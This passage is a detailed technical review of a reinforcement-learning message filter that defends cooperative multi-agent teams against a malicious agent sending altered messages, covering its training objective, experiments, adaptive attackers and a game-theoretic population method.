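The maximum is at $h = 0.5$ for $\beta_1 = 1$ and at $h > 0.999$ for the published value, $\beta_1 = 0.001$. When the weight is small, the reward determines the decision whenever one choice has a clearly higher reward.

The PPO ratio contains only the detector's parameters, so no gradient from the reward reaches the reconstructor, and it doesn't learn which errors matter to the receivers. Suppose the original message is (1, 0) and the receivers use only the first number. Reconstructing it as (1, 0.6) gives a squared error of 0.36 but doesn't affect their actions, whereas (0.6, 0) has a smaller error, 0.16, but could change an action. Training the reconstructor on the receivers' Q-values could correct this, but would tie it to those receivers.

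### Why reward alone explores badly

Xue and colleagues added the labels because unguided exploration in a large message space can leave the detector stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Early in training, the reconstructor's output is close to arbitrary, so flagging a malicious message replaces it with another bad one, and flagging an honest message destroys good information. The detector therefore learns from the reward to stop flagging, which is correct at that point but wrong once the reconstructor is trained.

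A detector that has almost stopped flagging has trouble adapting when circumstances change. If it flags one kind of malicious message with probability 0.02, a batch with a hundred such messages contains two flags on average, and about 13 percent of such batches contain none. The unflagged messages provide little information about the effect of flagging. If flagging a message would raise the return by 9 points, the advantage of flagging it is 8.82, but that of letting it pass is only −0.18, which normal variation in the return easily hides.

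On the map where three Banelings attack a Hydralisk, the team's win rate and return collapsed early in the filter's training, then recovered. Xue and colleagues attribute the collapse to exploration.

A common way to encourage exploration is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable. Schulman and colleagues include it as an option in PPO, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends it. The filter's published objective has no entropy bonus. Adding one would make flags more random for honest and malicious messages alike, whereas labels push the detector towards flagging malicious messages and away from flagging honest ones.

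How much the labels help depends on their weight. For a malicious message whose flag raises the expected return by $\Delta$, one can compare the average gradients of the two terms with respect to the log-odds of a flag:

$$\text{reward: } h(1-h)\,\Delta \qquad\qquad \text{labels: } \beta_1(1-h)$$

With $\Delta = 9$, $\beta_1 = 0.001$ and a flag probability of 0.5, the reward gradient is 2.25 and the label gradient is 0.0005. The two are equal only when the flag probability falls to about 0.0001. At that point the detector flags so few messages that the reward provides almost no training signal, while the labels still push the detector in the right direction. The labels therefore serve mainly to keep the detector from ceasing to flag messages altogether. Many PPO implementations rescale advantages to a standard size, which would give the labels more influence when returns are large. Xue and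 colleagues don't mention rescaling and report no results for other weights, so it is unclear how much the labels and the reward each contribute to the detector's performance.

The true labels and original messages both come from simulated attacks. Neither is available in a real attack, so if a team encountered a new kind of attack after deployment, someone would have to simulate it before the team could retrain its filter with this objective.

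### Training steps and settings

The training proceeds in this order:

1. Train the team with its communication method, using the settings from the method's original paper, and freeze it.
2. Choose a malicious agent and train the attacker with no filter present.
3. Freeze the attacker. In the predator-prey task, this happens when the team's test return has fallen to 23, or to 20 in the version where each failed catch costs 0.5 points.
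4. Run episodes with the attacker active. At each step, record the original and altered messages and their labels, draw the flags, replace the flagged messages and let the team act.
5. Estimate the advantages from the team rewards. Update the detector with the PPO and cross-entropy terms and the reconstructor with the squared error.
6. Repeat the last two steps with new episodes until the team return stops improving.

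After training, the filter needs only its two networks. The labels, the originals and the function $V$ have no further use.

The attacker, the detector and the reconstructor each have three layers of 64 neurons. Xue and colleagues train them with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.001, which they describe as the best value. The clip range $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The penalty weight in the attacker's objective, $\alpha$, and the two weights in the filter's objective, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, are all 0.001. They repeat each experiment with five random seeds.

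The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal but have very different effects. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. The reconstructor's parameters appear only in the squared error, so multiplying that term by 0.001 shrinks the gradient and the measure alike. The updates stay almost the same, and the exact value of $\beta_2$ hardly matters. The value of $\beta_1$ matters because the detector's parameters also appear in the PPO term, so $\beta_1$ determines the balance between that term and the one it multiplies.

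### Many flags sharing one reward

A predator-prey episode lasts up to 60 steps. With three messages per step, the detector makes up to 180 decisions, but the team gets at most six catches. The reward doesn't show which flags contributed to a catch, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Part of the problem arises within a single step, because all the flags in that step share one advantage. Suppose the detector correctly flags the malicious message but also flags an honest one. If the team then does better than expected, the advantage is positive, and PPO makes both flags more likely. This error averages out over many episodes, because the false alarm also occurs in steps where nothing else went well, but averaging takes a lot of data when a flag has a small effect. Suppose a false alarm lowers the return by 1, and everything else makes the return vary with a standard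 deviation of 10. Estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 800 cases with the false alarm and 800 without. For a miss that lowers the return by 10, eight cases of each kind give the same relative precision. The detector can therefore learn from reward to avoid disastrous misses long before it learns to avoid slightly harmful false alarms.

Larger teams make the filter harder to train. In the more difficult of Xue and colleagues' two traffic tasks, 20 cars exchange messages. If training computes one PPO ratio for all the flags at a step, that ratio is the product of 20 separate ratios, one per message. It passes the upper clipping limit of 1.5 when the probability of each chosen flag rises by about 2 percent. Computing a separate ratio for each message would avoid this, though all the ratios would still use the same advantage estimate.

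The other part of the problem is delay. The one-step advantage contains the effect of a flag on later rewards only if $V$ predicts it. When a malicious message sends a predator the wrong way, a value function that sees only messages may not register that anything is wrong. Schulman and colleagues describe an estimate that adds up the surprises of later steps as well:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)$$

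With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unpredicted loss of 10 points three steps later lowers the estimated advantage of the current flags by 8.3 if $\lambda = 0.95$, and not at all if $\lambda = 0$. A larger $\lambda$ also makes the estimate noisier, because it then includes the consequences of every flag in between.

A simulator allows a more direct measurement. The training program could save the state before a flag, run the episode from there with and without the flag, and treat the difference in return as the flag's effect. Using the same random numbers in both runs would remove some of the noise. Doing this for 180 flags would require 180 additional partial episodes, so it would make sense only for a sample of them. Xue and colleagues don't describe such comparisons. In their method, only the cross-entropy term gives each flag a separate signal, and that signal concerns the message's origin, not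 its effect on the team.

### Learning to reject false electricity readings

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, also use reinforcement learning to train a detector, but they put the labels into the reward. Their system protects a model that forecasts electricity demand from meter readings, which an attacker may have altered. Six specialist networks each examine one kind of evidence and send a confidence value to a coordinator, which accepts or rejects the current window of readings. All seven learn from one shared reward:

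$$r = \alpha\,\text{AG} - \beta\,\text{AM} - \gamma\,\text{FA} - \delta\,\text{LP}$$

The four terms are the gain in forecast accuracy from avoiding an adversarial error, the penalty for missing an attack, the penalty for a false alarm and the penalty for computing time. (The weights here are unrelated to the symbols in Xue and colleagues' formulas.)

The decisions are sequential because the system keeps a record of trusted readings. An accepted window enters the record unchanged, while a rejected one enters only after repair or as a substitute forecast. A missed attack can therefore distort the evidence for later decisions. But the penalty for a miss is immediate and applies to a single accept-or-reject decision, so it is much clearer which decision earned it than with 180 flags in a predator-prey episode. In exchange, the designers have to decide in advance how bad a miss is compared with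 a false alarm, whereas with Xue and colleagues' team reward, the relative harm of the two errors emerges from the task.

The paper compares its coordinator with one trained on labels alone. The F1 score in the table combines the share of rejections that are correct with the share of attacks the system rejects. GRPO, a variant of PPO, scores each decision against a group of sampled alternatives.

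| Training | F1 score | False-alarm rate | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, neural network | 0.951 | 3.4% | 0.080 |
| Reinforcement learning, PPO | 0.957 | 2.8% | 0.070 |
| Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 0.965 | 2.2% | 0.059 |

Reinforcement learning barely improved the F1 score but lowered the combined penalty for misses, false alarms and delay by 12 percent with PPO and 26 percent with GRPO. This penalty resembles the reward that the system trained on, so an improvement is expected. Reinforcement learning also retrained the six specialists, so the gain may not come from the coordinator's decisions. The choice of algorithm made a much larger difference in one test on Romanian electricity data, where the F1 score was 0.778 with PPO and 0.991 with GRPO. Xue and colleagues tried only PPO.

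As in Xue and colleagues' filter, the repair step doesn't learn from reward. It finds a similar window in the same customer's clean history and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspect readings. If no past window is similar enough, the system skips the repair and uses a simple forecast. This check reduced the share of repairs that made the forecast noticeably worse from 5.4 to 2.1 percent, while the share of distortion removed fell only slightly, from 63.4 to 61.8 percent. Xue and colleagues' filter instead sends every flagged message to the reconstructor and always passes the result to the receivers.

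## Tests against a fixed attacker

Xue and colleagues (2022) tested the filter on three tasks, each with a different communication method. Most of the teams had three to five agents, and the largest had twenty. In the tests described here, the attacker stopped learning before the filter began to train.

### The three tasks

In Predator Prey, three predators communicate through CommNet as they hunt six prey on a 7-by-7 grid. The prey move at random, and a team that catches all six scores 60 points. Together, the predators see at most 27 of the 49 cells. Since a catch takes two predators, messages can help them find each other and agree on when to try. Xue and colleagues used one version of the task with no penalty for failed attempts and another that deducts half a point for each. In the second version, a false message that makes a predator try alone immediately lowers the score.

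In Traffic Junction, cars that communicate through TarMAC follow fixed routes across a grid. At each step, a car either drives on or brakes. It sees only the 3-by-3 area around it, so without messages it can't detect another car approaching the same junction from outside that area. The easy version has one junction of two one-way roads on a 7-by-7 grid, with up to five cars. The hard version has four connected junctions of two-way roads on an 18-by-18 grid, with up to twenty cars.

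Each collision carries a 10-point penalty. At every step, a car also loses 0.01 points for each step it has already spent on the road, so its total delay penalty takes about 45 steps to match the penalty for one collision. Braking when in doubt therefore loses few points, which may be why cars without messages do fairly well. Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who introduced the task, found that communication helped more as the cars' field of view shrank. With CommNet, even cars that saw nothing succeeded 90 percent of the time. Xue and colleagues' cars can see their immediate surroundings, which leaves an attacker less to exploit.

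The third task uses NDQ on two StarCraft II maps. In one, an Overseer has to guide two Roaches, and in the other, three Banelings have to strike together. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy at its "hard" setting. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) cautions that communication may be less important in some environments of the StarCraft benchmark than in other tasks. If units can win without messages, an attack on the messages does little and a filter has nothing to restore. Xue and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing maps on which the agents need to communicate.

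### The protocol

Xue and colleagues picked one agent in each trained team at random to be malicious. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and report 95 percent confidence intervals. These intervals show how much the results varied between runs, but not how much they might change under a different kind of attack.

The filter was trained and tested against the same attacker. This is a reasonable first test, since a filter that fails against the attacker it was trained on is unlikely to work against a new one.

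### Results with one malicious agent

The attack on CommNet lowered the average return by 40 percent in the version without penalties and by 33 percent in the version with them. Xue and colleagues stopped training the attackers when the return had fallen to 23 and 20 points, respectively, so the original returns must have been about 38 and 30. The loss equaled one and a half catches per episode without penalties and about one with them. Because the researchers chose these stopping points in advance, the percentages don't show how much damage the attackers could have done with more training.

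In both versions, the return rose steadily towards the unattacked team's once the filter began training. Xue and colleagues plot this recovery but don't state a final value.

The paper gives exact figures for TarMAC. The table shows success rates in percent, with 95 percent intervals. The last column divides the improvement from the filter by the loss from the attack.

| Traffic Junction | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter | Loss recovered |
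|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 4.68 | 96.41 ± 1.38 | 73% |
| Hard | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 88.75 ± 7.29 | 93.23 ± 8.11 | 73% |

In the easy version, the filter clearly helped. Its benefit was 9.2 percentage points, give or take about 4.9 if the runs are independent. The team still failed in 3.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent before the attack.

The results for the hard version are much less conclusive. The intervals with and without the filter overlap almost completely, and one extends above 100 percent, which shows how rough an interval from five runs can be. The estimated benefit is 4.5 points, give or take about 10.9, so the data are compatible with the filter helping a lot or doing harm. The damage from the attack is also uncertain, at 6.2 points give or take 7.3, so it is probably a coincidence that both versions come out at 73 percent. Comparing each team with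 itself before and after adding the filter might have given a clearer answer, but Xue and colleagues don't report results for individual runs.

One malicious car among twenty also has less influence than one among five, which may explain why the attack did less damage in the hard version.

Xue and colleagues don't compare these results with a team that has no messages. Das and colleagues tested such a team when they introduced TarMAC, on maps of the same size and with the same numbers of cars. It succeeded 84.9 percent of the time in the easy version and 74.1 percent in the hard one. By this standard, the attack removed most of the benefit of communication in the easy version, since the attacked team's 87.2 percent is only 2.3 points higher. In the hard version, the attacked team still did much better than cars without messages, even with no filter, so switching off the channel would have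 been worse than tolerating the attacker.

This comparison is only approximate. Das and colleagues' cars learned to drive without messages, whereas a team that had learned to rely on messages would probably do worse if the messages stopped. The benefit of communication also varies between implementations. In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020), cars in a hard version of the task succeeded 48.10 percent of the time without messages and 89.24 percent with TarMAC, a much larger gap than Das and colleagues found. Measuring how much of the benefit Xue and colleagues' attacker destroyed and their filter restored would require a no-message team in their own set-up.

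With NDQ, the win rate fell sharply under attack on both StarCraft II maps. The filter brought it back to around 60 percent on the Baneling map and 55 percent on the Overseer map. Xue and colleagues show the win rates before and during the attack only as curves, so these results are hard to compare precisely with the 73 percent for Traffic Junction. Teams using the filter still lost about 40 to 45 percent of their games, but some of those losses would have happened without an attacker.

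The average for the Overseer map may also hide large differences. Only the Overseer knows where the enemies are, but a random choice makes it the malicious agent one time in three. Suppose the filtered team won 80 percent of its games when a Roach was malicious and 5 percent when the Overseer was. The average over all three choices would be 55 percent, even though the filter worked only when the malicious agent had little useful information to send. Xue and colleagues don't report which agents they drew. If they drew a new one for each of the five runs, there was a 13 percent chance that they never drew the Overseer.

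### Results with two malicious agents

Xue and colleagues considered two attackers unreasonable in a team of three, although an appendix includes some tests with that setup. For their main experiments, they added a third Roach to the Overseer map and a fourth Baneling to the other map, then picked two of the four agents at random as attackers. Each benign agent received three messages, two of them malicious.

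The attackers learned to disrupt the team in fewer training steps than a single attacker had needed. The filter still restored coordination, but took many more steps to do so.

The slower recovery is unsurprising because the filter has to learn how two attackers behave, and its reconstructor has to undo both kinds of distortion without information about which agent sent a message. The detector is also more likely to miss at least one malicious message. If it catches each one with a probability of 0.9 and its errors are independent, it catches both in only 81 percent of steps.

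The effect of the second attacker is harder to judge because the tasks changed too. Three Banelings are just enough to destroy the Hydralisk, so a team of four can probably lose one and still destroy it. On the other map, the chance that the Overseer is malicious rises from one third to one half. Also running the four-agent maps with a single attacker would have separated the effect of the second attacker from that of the larger team. Xue and colleagues also didn't test attackers that had trained together.

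### Removing half of the filter

To test whether the filter needs both of its networks, Xue and colleagues disabled each in turn, using one scenario for each communication method. When they replaced the reconstructor with a random message generator, the agents hardly recovered from the attack. Results were also poor when they removed the detector and repaired the message of a randomly chosen agent. They conclude that both networks are critical.

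The result of the test without the reconstructor has two possible explanations. Random messages may have confused the receivers. The detector may also have learned from the team's reward to stop flagging messages, because the replacements never improved, which would have let the attack through. Figures on how often the detector flagged messages would have shown which explanation was right.

The test without the detector is a weak baseline because it picks the suspected agent at random. A random choice finds the malicious agent a third of the time in a team of three and 5 percent of the time in a team of twenty. Even in the smaller team, the chance of finding it five times in a row is 0.4 percent. The complete filter could outperform this baseline with a mediocre detector, so the result shows that the filter needs some way to find malicious messages, but not that the trained detector is good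 at finding them.

The simulator's records would have allowed more informative tests. Replacing the detector's output with the true labels would have isolated the loss caused by the reconstructor, and replacing the reconstructor's estimates with the original messages would have isolated the loss caused by the detector. In the easy version of Traffic Junction, where the filtered team was 3.5 percentage points below the unattacked one, these tests would have shown which network to improve.

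### What Xue and colleagues did not measure

The main results are all returns, success rates or win rates. Xue and colleagues don't report how many malicious messages the detector finds or how many honest ones it flags. A detector that finds every malicious message but is paired with a poor reconstructor could produce the same success rate as one that misses many but is paired with an excellent reconstructor. The success rate is therefore of little help to a user who wants to know whether a flag is reliable, for instance to remove a hacked robot from a fleet.

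The researchers also never ran the filter without an attack. This is a serious omission, because a team in normal use might go for a long time without meeting an attacker, and during that time the filter can only do harm. They already had the trained teams and filters, so they could easily have tested this by switching off the attacker.

Xue and colleagues retrained attackers to beat the finished filter, but they didn't test it on unfamiliar attackers trained independently of it. A simple check would have been to train five attackers against the same team, train a filter on one and test it on the other four. They could also have moved the attacker to a different agent, since a detector that has learned what a corrupted Overseer sends may not recognise messages from a corrupted Roach.

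### A later test by other researchers

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the original experiments by October 2026. However, in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the filter with their own defence, DMAC, which retrains agents to rely less on a few important channels. They list the filter as R-MACRL, which is Xue and colleagues' name for the version trained against a whole population of attackers, but describe only the detector and the reconstructor.

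Ma and colleagues used two newer communication methods, T2MAC and I2C, in which agents learn whom to communicate with. The four tasks were a StarCraft II map with nine agents, a navigation task with seven, a version of Traffic Junction with ten and a version of Predator Prey with eight. One of their attacks sends random messages within the valid range and can't adapt to a defence, so it is the closer match to a fixed attacker. The table shows win rates, meaning the percentage of episodes in which the team completes its task.

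| Method and task | No attack | No attack, filter | Random messages | Random messages, filter | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, StarCraft II | 81.2 | 80.9 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 9% |
| T2MAC, navigation | 87.4 | 84.9 | 37.7 | 42.6 | 10% |
| T2MAC, Traffic Junction | 91.7 | 90.8 | 43.6 | 49.1 | 11% |
| T2MAC, Predator Prey | 88.6 | 88.0 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 2% |
| I2C, StarCraft II | 76.9 | 76.1 | 27.4 | 30.5 | 6% |
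| I2C, navigation | 80.1 | 79.8 | 30.8 | 39.4 | 17% |
| I2C, Traffic Junction | 85.2 | 86.2 | 38.2 | 42.7 | 10% |
| I2C, Predator Prey | 82.4 | 82.9 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 5% |

The filter recovered between 2 and 17 percent of the loss, far less than the 73 percent in Xue and colleagues' Traffic Junction tests. It recovered between 1 and 17 percent against an attacker that had learned its messages through reinforcement learning.

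A reconstructor can recover nothing from random messages. The attack was also much more severe than Xue and colleagues' attack on Traffic Junction. It lowered win rates by 47 to 50 points, whereas their trained attacker lowered TarMAC's success rate by 6 to 13 points. The tasks were still winnable under these conditions, since teams retrained with DMAC achieved win rates of 66 to 74 percent against the same random messages.

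This comparison warrants caution because Ma and colleagues had an interest in showing that DMAC was better, they give no confidence intervals, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how they trained the filter or how many messages their attacks corrupted. A filter trained on a different attack, or for too short a time, could easily have done this badly. Both sets of results could be right if the filter works well against a moderate attack it has trained on and poorly against a severe or unfamiliar one.

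Ma and colleagues also tested the filter without an attacker. It lowered the win rate in six of the eight cases, by between 0.3 and 2.5 points, and raised it slightly in the other two. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. They attribute the decline on the StarCraft II map with T2MAC to the filter altering correct messages.

Even a small drop in win rate without an attack matters if attacks are rare. In the navigation task with T2MAC, the filter lowered the win rate by 2.5 points without an attack and raised it by 4.9 points against random messages. If these figures are accurate, the filter would improve the average win rate only if attacks occurred in more than about a third of episodes. On the StarCraft II map with the same method, the drop was 0.3 points and the gain 4.6, so the threshold would be about 6 percent of episodes.

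## Attackers that adapt to the filter

A filter that works well against one attacker can lose much of its effect once the attacker trains against it. Xue and colleagues showed this by reversing the roles in their earlier tests, freezing the trained filter and letting the attacker learn again against it. In the predator-prey task with CommNet, the team return gradually fell by around 30 percent in the version without penalties for failed catches and by around 20 percent in the version with them. NDQ's win rate on StarCraft II also dropped significantly.

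The filtered teams had nearly regained their unattacked returns of about 38 and 30 points, so these losses would leave them with about 27 and 24. The original attacks left the unfiltered teams with 23 and 20, so a filter may still be better than none even when attackers exploit it. The comparison is rough, because the researchers stopped training the original attackers when returns reached those levels, and more training might have done more damage.

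A retrained attacker can get past the filter by sending messages that the detector rarely flags, or by sending messages that do get flagged and exploiting how the reconstructor changes them. For example, if the reconstructor replaces a flagged message $m'$ with $0.8\,(m'-2)$, an attacker that wants the receivers to get a 3 can send 5.75, because $0.8 \times 3.75 = 3$. The detector will almost certainly flag such an extreme message, which triggers the change the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the reconstructor to find such messages, since it can try different ones and learn from the team's rewards. If the filter replaced every flagged message with the same average message, the attacker could still block information, but it couldn't use flagged messages to choose what the receivers read.

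A defender can retrain the filter against the new attacker, but the attacker can then retrain too, and the new filter may no longer handle the old attack.

### The zero-sum game

Xue and colleagues treat this contest as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. The attacker chooses an adversarial policy $\pi_\xi$ and the defender chooses a filter $\pi_\zeta$. The defender's utility is the expected team return, and the attacker's utility is the negative of it. The defender's objective is

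$$\max_{\pi_\zeta}\;\min_{\pi_\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi_\xi,\pi_\zeta\right].$$

The inner part of the optimisation finds the attacker policy that lowers the team return the most for a given filter. The outer part chooses the filter that gives the highest return against its worst attacker. By contrast, training a single filter only maximises the return against one given attacker.

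The inner minimiser is the attacker's best response to the filter. Xue and colleagues call it the best response "of the defender" in both the preprint and the published version, and they also swap the names of the two policy spaces in the same passage. The formula is correct, because it minimises over the attacker's policies.

They aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the game's value, the payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. To get this guarantee, the defender may have to choose at random among several filters.

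### Two filters against two attackers

An invented example shows why. The table gives the team return for each pairing.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 28 |
| Filter 2 | 34 | 38 |

Suppose the two sides take turns retraining, always against the opponent's latest policy. The defender starts with filter 1, the better choice against attacker 1. The attacker responds with attacker 2, which lowers the return from 40 to 28. The defender switches to filter 2 and gets 38. The attacker then returns to attacker 1, which lowers the return to 34, and the defender goes back to filter 1, so the cycle repeats indefinitely.

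If the defender has to settle on one filter, filter 2 is the safer choice, because it guarantees 34 and filter 1 guarantees only 28. But the defender can do better by using filter 1 with probability $x$ and filter 2 otherwise. The expected return is then

$$40x + 34(1-x) = 34 + 6x$$

against attacker 1 and

$$28x + 38(1-x) = 38 - 10x$$

against attacker 2. Raising $x$ improves the first result and worsens the second, so the worst case is best where the two are equal, at $x = \tfrac14$. The defender uses filter 1 a quarter of the time and guarantees an average of 35.5, compared with 34 for filter 2 alone. The attacker's best mixture uses attacker 1 five-eighths of the time, which holds either filter to 35.5.

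The guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing which filter is active. An attacker who could identify the filter immediately would use the policy of attacker 2 against filter 1 and the policy of attacker 1 against filter 2. The average return would be $0.25 \times 28 + 0.75 \times 34 = 32.5$, so the mixture would do worse than filter 2 alone. This is a realistic concern because a malicious agent also receives filtered messages and could look for signs of which filter is in use. Drawing a new filter for every episode would prevent the attacker from using this knowledge in later episodes, but the attacker could still identify the filter during an episode.

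### How R-MACRL builds its populations

Nobody can write down a table of all possible filters and attackers, so R-MACRL, the method Xue and colleagues propose, starts with a small table and adds policies that exploit the current ones. It applies policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO extends the older double oracle algorithm, which adds exact best responses to a table of exact payoffs. PSRO instead trains approximate best responses by reinforcement learning and estimates the payoffs by simulation.

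R-MACRL works as follows:

1. Start with a small population of filters and a small population of attackers. Run episodes with every pairing and enter the average team returns in a payoff table.
2. Begin with a mixture that gives each policy in a population the same probability.
3. Train a new attacker against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers.
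4. Add both to their populations and run the missing pairings.
5. Compute the equilibrium mixtures for the larger table, for example by linear programming.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the best responses are already in the populations or the number of iterations reaches a preset maximum.

The output is a mixture of filters and a mixture of attackers. To train against a mixture, PSRO draws one opponent policy for each episode and keeps it fixed throughout that episode, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. R-MACRL uses the same PPO-based objectives as before, but with a mixture in place of the single fixed opponent.

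In the invented example, suppose a new filter earns 37.5 on average against the attackers' mixture, and a new attacker holds the filters' mixture to 33. Both improve on 35.5, so the program adds both to the table, which grows from four entries to nine. The program then has to estimate the five new entries.

If the two new policies are exact best responses, they also bound the value of the full game. The defender can guarantee at least 33, because no attacker can push the score of its current mixture below that. It cannot guarantee more than 37.5, because no filter does better against the attackers' mixture. The difference of 4.5 measures exploitability, the total that the two sides could gain by switching to their best responses. It is zero at an equilibrium of the full game.

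Keeping old policies in the populations protects against the cycle described above. If a new filter fails against an old attacker, the failure enters the table and can affect the next equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues trace this idea partly to research on co-evolution, where populations of competing programs also cycled and lost abilities that later became useful again.

The equilibrium can still give an attacker too low a probability. If the probability is zero, the next filter never trains against that attacker. Lanctot and colleagues therefore propose a minimum probability of $\gamma/n$ for each of $n$ policies, where $\gamma$ is an exploration setting, unrelated to the discount factor. With five attackers and $\gamma = 0.25$, each attacker would appear in at least 5 percent of training episodes. Xue and colleagues use the equilibrium probabilities directly and describe no such minimum.

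The stopping rule is also hard to apply to neural networks. Double oracle can check whether a best response is already in the table, but two networks from separate training runs are practically never identical. Bighashdel and colleagues list two practical alternatives, stopping after a fixed number of iterations or when the gain from a new policy falls below a threshold. Xue and colleagues don't report how many iterations they ran or how many filters and attackers they ended up with.

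### How much R-MACRL improved the team return

Xue and colleagues use expected utility, or team return, to compare R-MACRL with a single filter. Higher values are better, including for TarMAC, where all values are negative because the rewards are penalties. The table includes their 95 percent intervals.

| Malicious agents | Method and task | R-MACRL | Single filter | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
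| One | CommNet, no penalty | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 40.74 ± 0.23 | Separate |
| One | CommNet, penalty | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 31.91 ± 0.94 | Separate |
| One | TarMAC, easy | −4.08 ± 0.04 | −4.24 ± 0.08 | Separate |
| One | TarMAC, hard | −9.33 ± 0.29 | −9.80 ± 0.08 | Separate |
| One | NDQ, three Banelings | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 11.32 ± 0.15 | Separate |
| One | NDQ, Overseer and two Roaches | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 16.33 ± 0.54 | Separate |
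| Two | NDQ, four Banelings | 15.86 ± 0.08 | 15.50 ± 0.29 | Overlap |
| Two | NDQ, Overseer and three Roaches | 18.39 ± 0.80 | 17.03 ± 0.53 | Separate |
| Two | CommNet, no penalty | 41.64 ± 1.90 | 41.25 ± 1.21 | Overlap |
| Two | CommNet, penalty | 36.83 ± 1.71 | 35.27 ± 0.66 | Overlap |
| Two | TarMAC, easy | −0.70 ± 0.00 | −0.80 ± 0.00 | Separate |
| Two | TarMAC, hard | −0.90 ± 0.00 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | Separate |

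With one malicious agent, R-MACRL was clearly better in all six tasks, though the gains were modest, between 2 and 11 percent. The gain was largest in Predator Prey with penalties and smallest in Predator Prey without them.

The evidence is weaker for two malicious agents. On the Overseer map, the intervals are only narrowly separate. For the four Banelings, they overlap very slightly, and the estimated gain is 0.36, with a margin of about ±0.30 if the runs are independent. The gains with CommNet are 0.39 ± 2.25 and 1.56 ± 1.83, so R-MACRL may have made no difference in either case.

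Several results have an interval of 0.00, which is puzzling because five separately trained attackers and filters should produce different returns. Rounding could hide a small variation, but it would be remarkable for the team return to agree to two decimal places across five training runs. The intervals may measure something narrower, such as the variation between repeated evaluations of the same policies.

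A more serious concern is that the returns reported for both defences under attack are higher than the unattacked returns. In Predator Prey without penalties, the unattacked return was about 38, but the table gives 41.75 for R-MACRL and 40.74 for the single filter. With penalties, both defences again exceed the unattacked return, which was about 30. A filter trained on team reward could in principle improve on the original messages, but it seems more likely that the returns came from different teams or were measured differently.

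The TarMAC values are even harder to reconcile. Under R-MACRL, the return with one malicious car is −4.08 in the easy version and −9.33 in the hard one, but with two it is −0.70 and −0.90. Adding an attacker should not remove most of the penalties, so the two sets of results probably use different scales. R-MACRL can be compared with the single filter within a row, but comparisons between rows are unreliable.

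The table also probably doesn't measure the worst case, which R-MACRL is supposed to improve. When the attacker retrained against the single CommNet filter, the return fell by around 30 percent, to about 27 if it started near the unattacked level. The table lists a return of 40.74 for the single filter in the same task. Either the scale has changed, or the filter faced attackers that had not trained specifically against it. Xue and colleagues don't specify which attackers they used for this comparison. If they used the population from R-MACRL's own training, only the mixture had trained against those attackers.

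A stricter test is to train new attackers against the finished defence. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, which applies PSRO to simulated robots whose observations or actions an attacker alters. They trained the new attackers from scratch against the finished robot controllers and reported the reward under the strongest attack. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) uses a similar procedure for teams, freezing the robust agents and then training a black-box attacker against them. Xue and colleagues put their single filter through this test but report no such result for the R-MACRL mixture. Their comparison shows that the mixture did better, but not how far an attacker trained against it could lower its return.

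The later test by Ma and colleagues doesn't settle this, because what they call R-MACRL may have been a single filter.

### What the equilibrium leaves out

The equilibrium mixture is optimal only for the policies in the table. Its performance against other attackers depends on how well the training searches for them.

PPO may miss the true best response. If it finds an attacker that lowers the return from 35.5 to 35, the mixture looks nearly optimal, even if a better attacker could lower it to 25. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that approximate best responses give only a lower bound on what a player could gain. They call an equilibrium "resource-bounded" when a search with limited resources finds no improvement, though a larger search might still find one.

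An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that learned attackers can fall well short of the worst case. The experiment limited how much an attacker's alteration could change from one step to the next. An attacker without this limit can use every attack available to one with it, yet the restricted attackers could do more damage. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit makes strong attacks easier to find, and that steady pressure in one direction makes it harder for a robot to keep its balance.

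R-MACRL's attackers also optimise a slightly different goal from the game's, because their objective includes a penalty for changing messages. They all share one design, so training more of them won't produce a pair that coordinates its lies, or a single attacker that alternates between completely honest messages and deceptive ones.

The filters also can't cover every defence. They all judge each message by its content alone, so a mixture of them, like a single filter, can't detect malicious messages that content alone doesn't reveal. If the best possible defence needs the sender's history or the receiver's observation, the equilibrium can't include it.

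The convergence guarantees for double oracle and PSRO apply to finite games. In the worst case, double oracle adds every strategy and can then solve the full game. Lanctot and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses all three moves. Xue and colleagues' attackers and filters are networks with continuous parameters, so there is no finite set of strategies to add.

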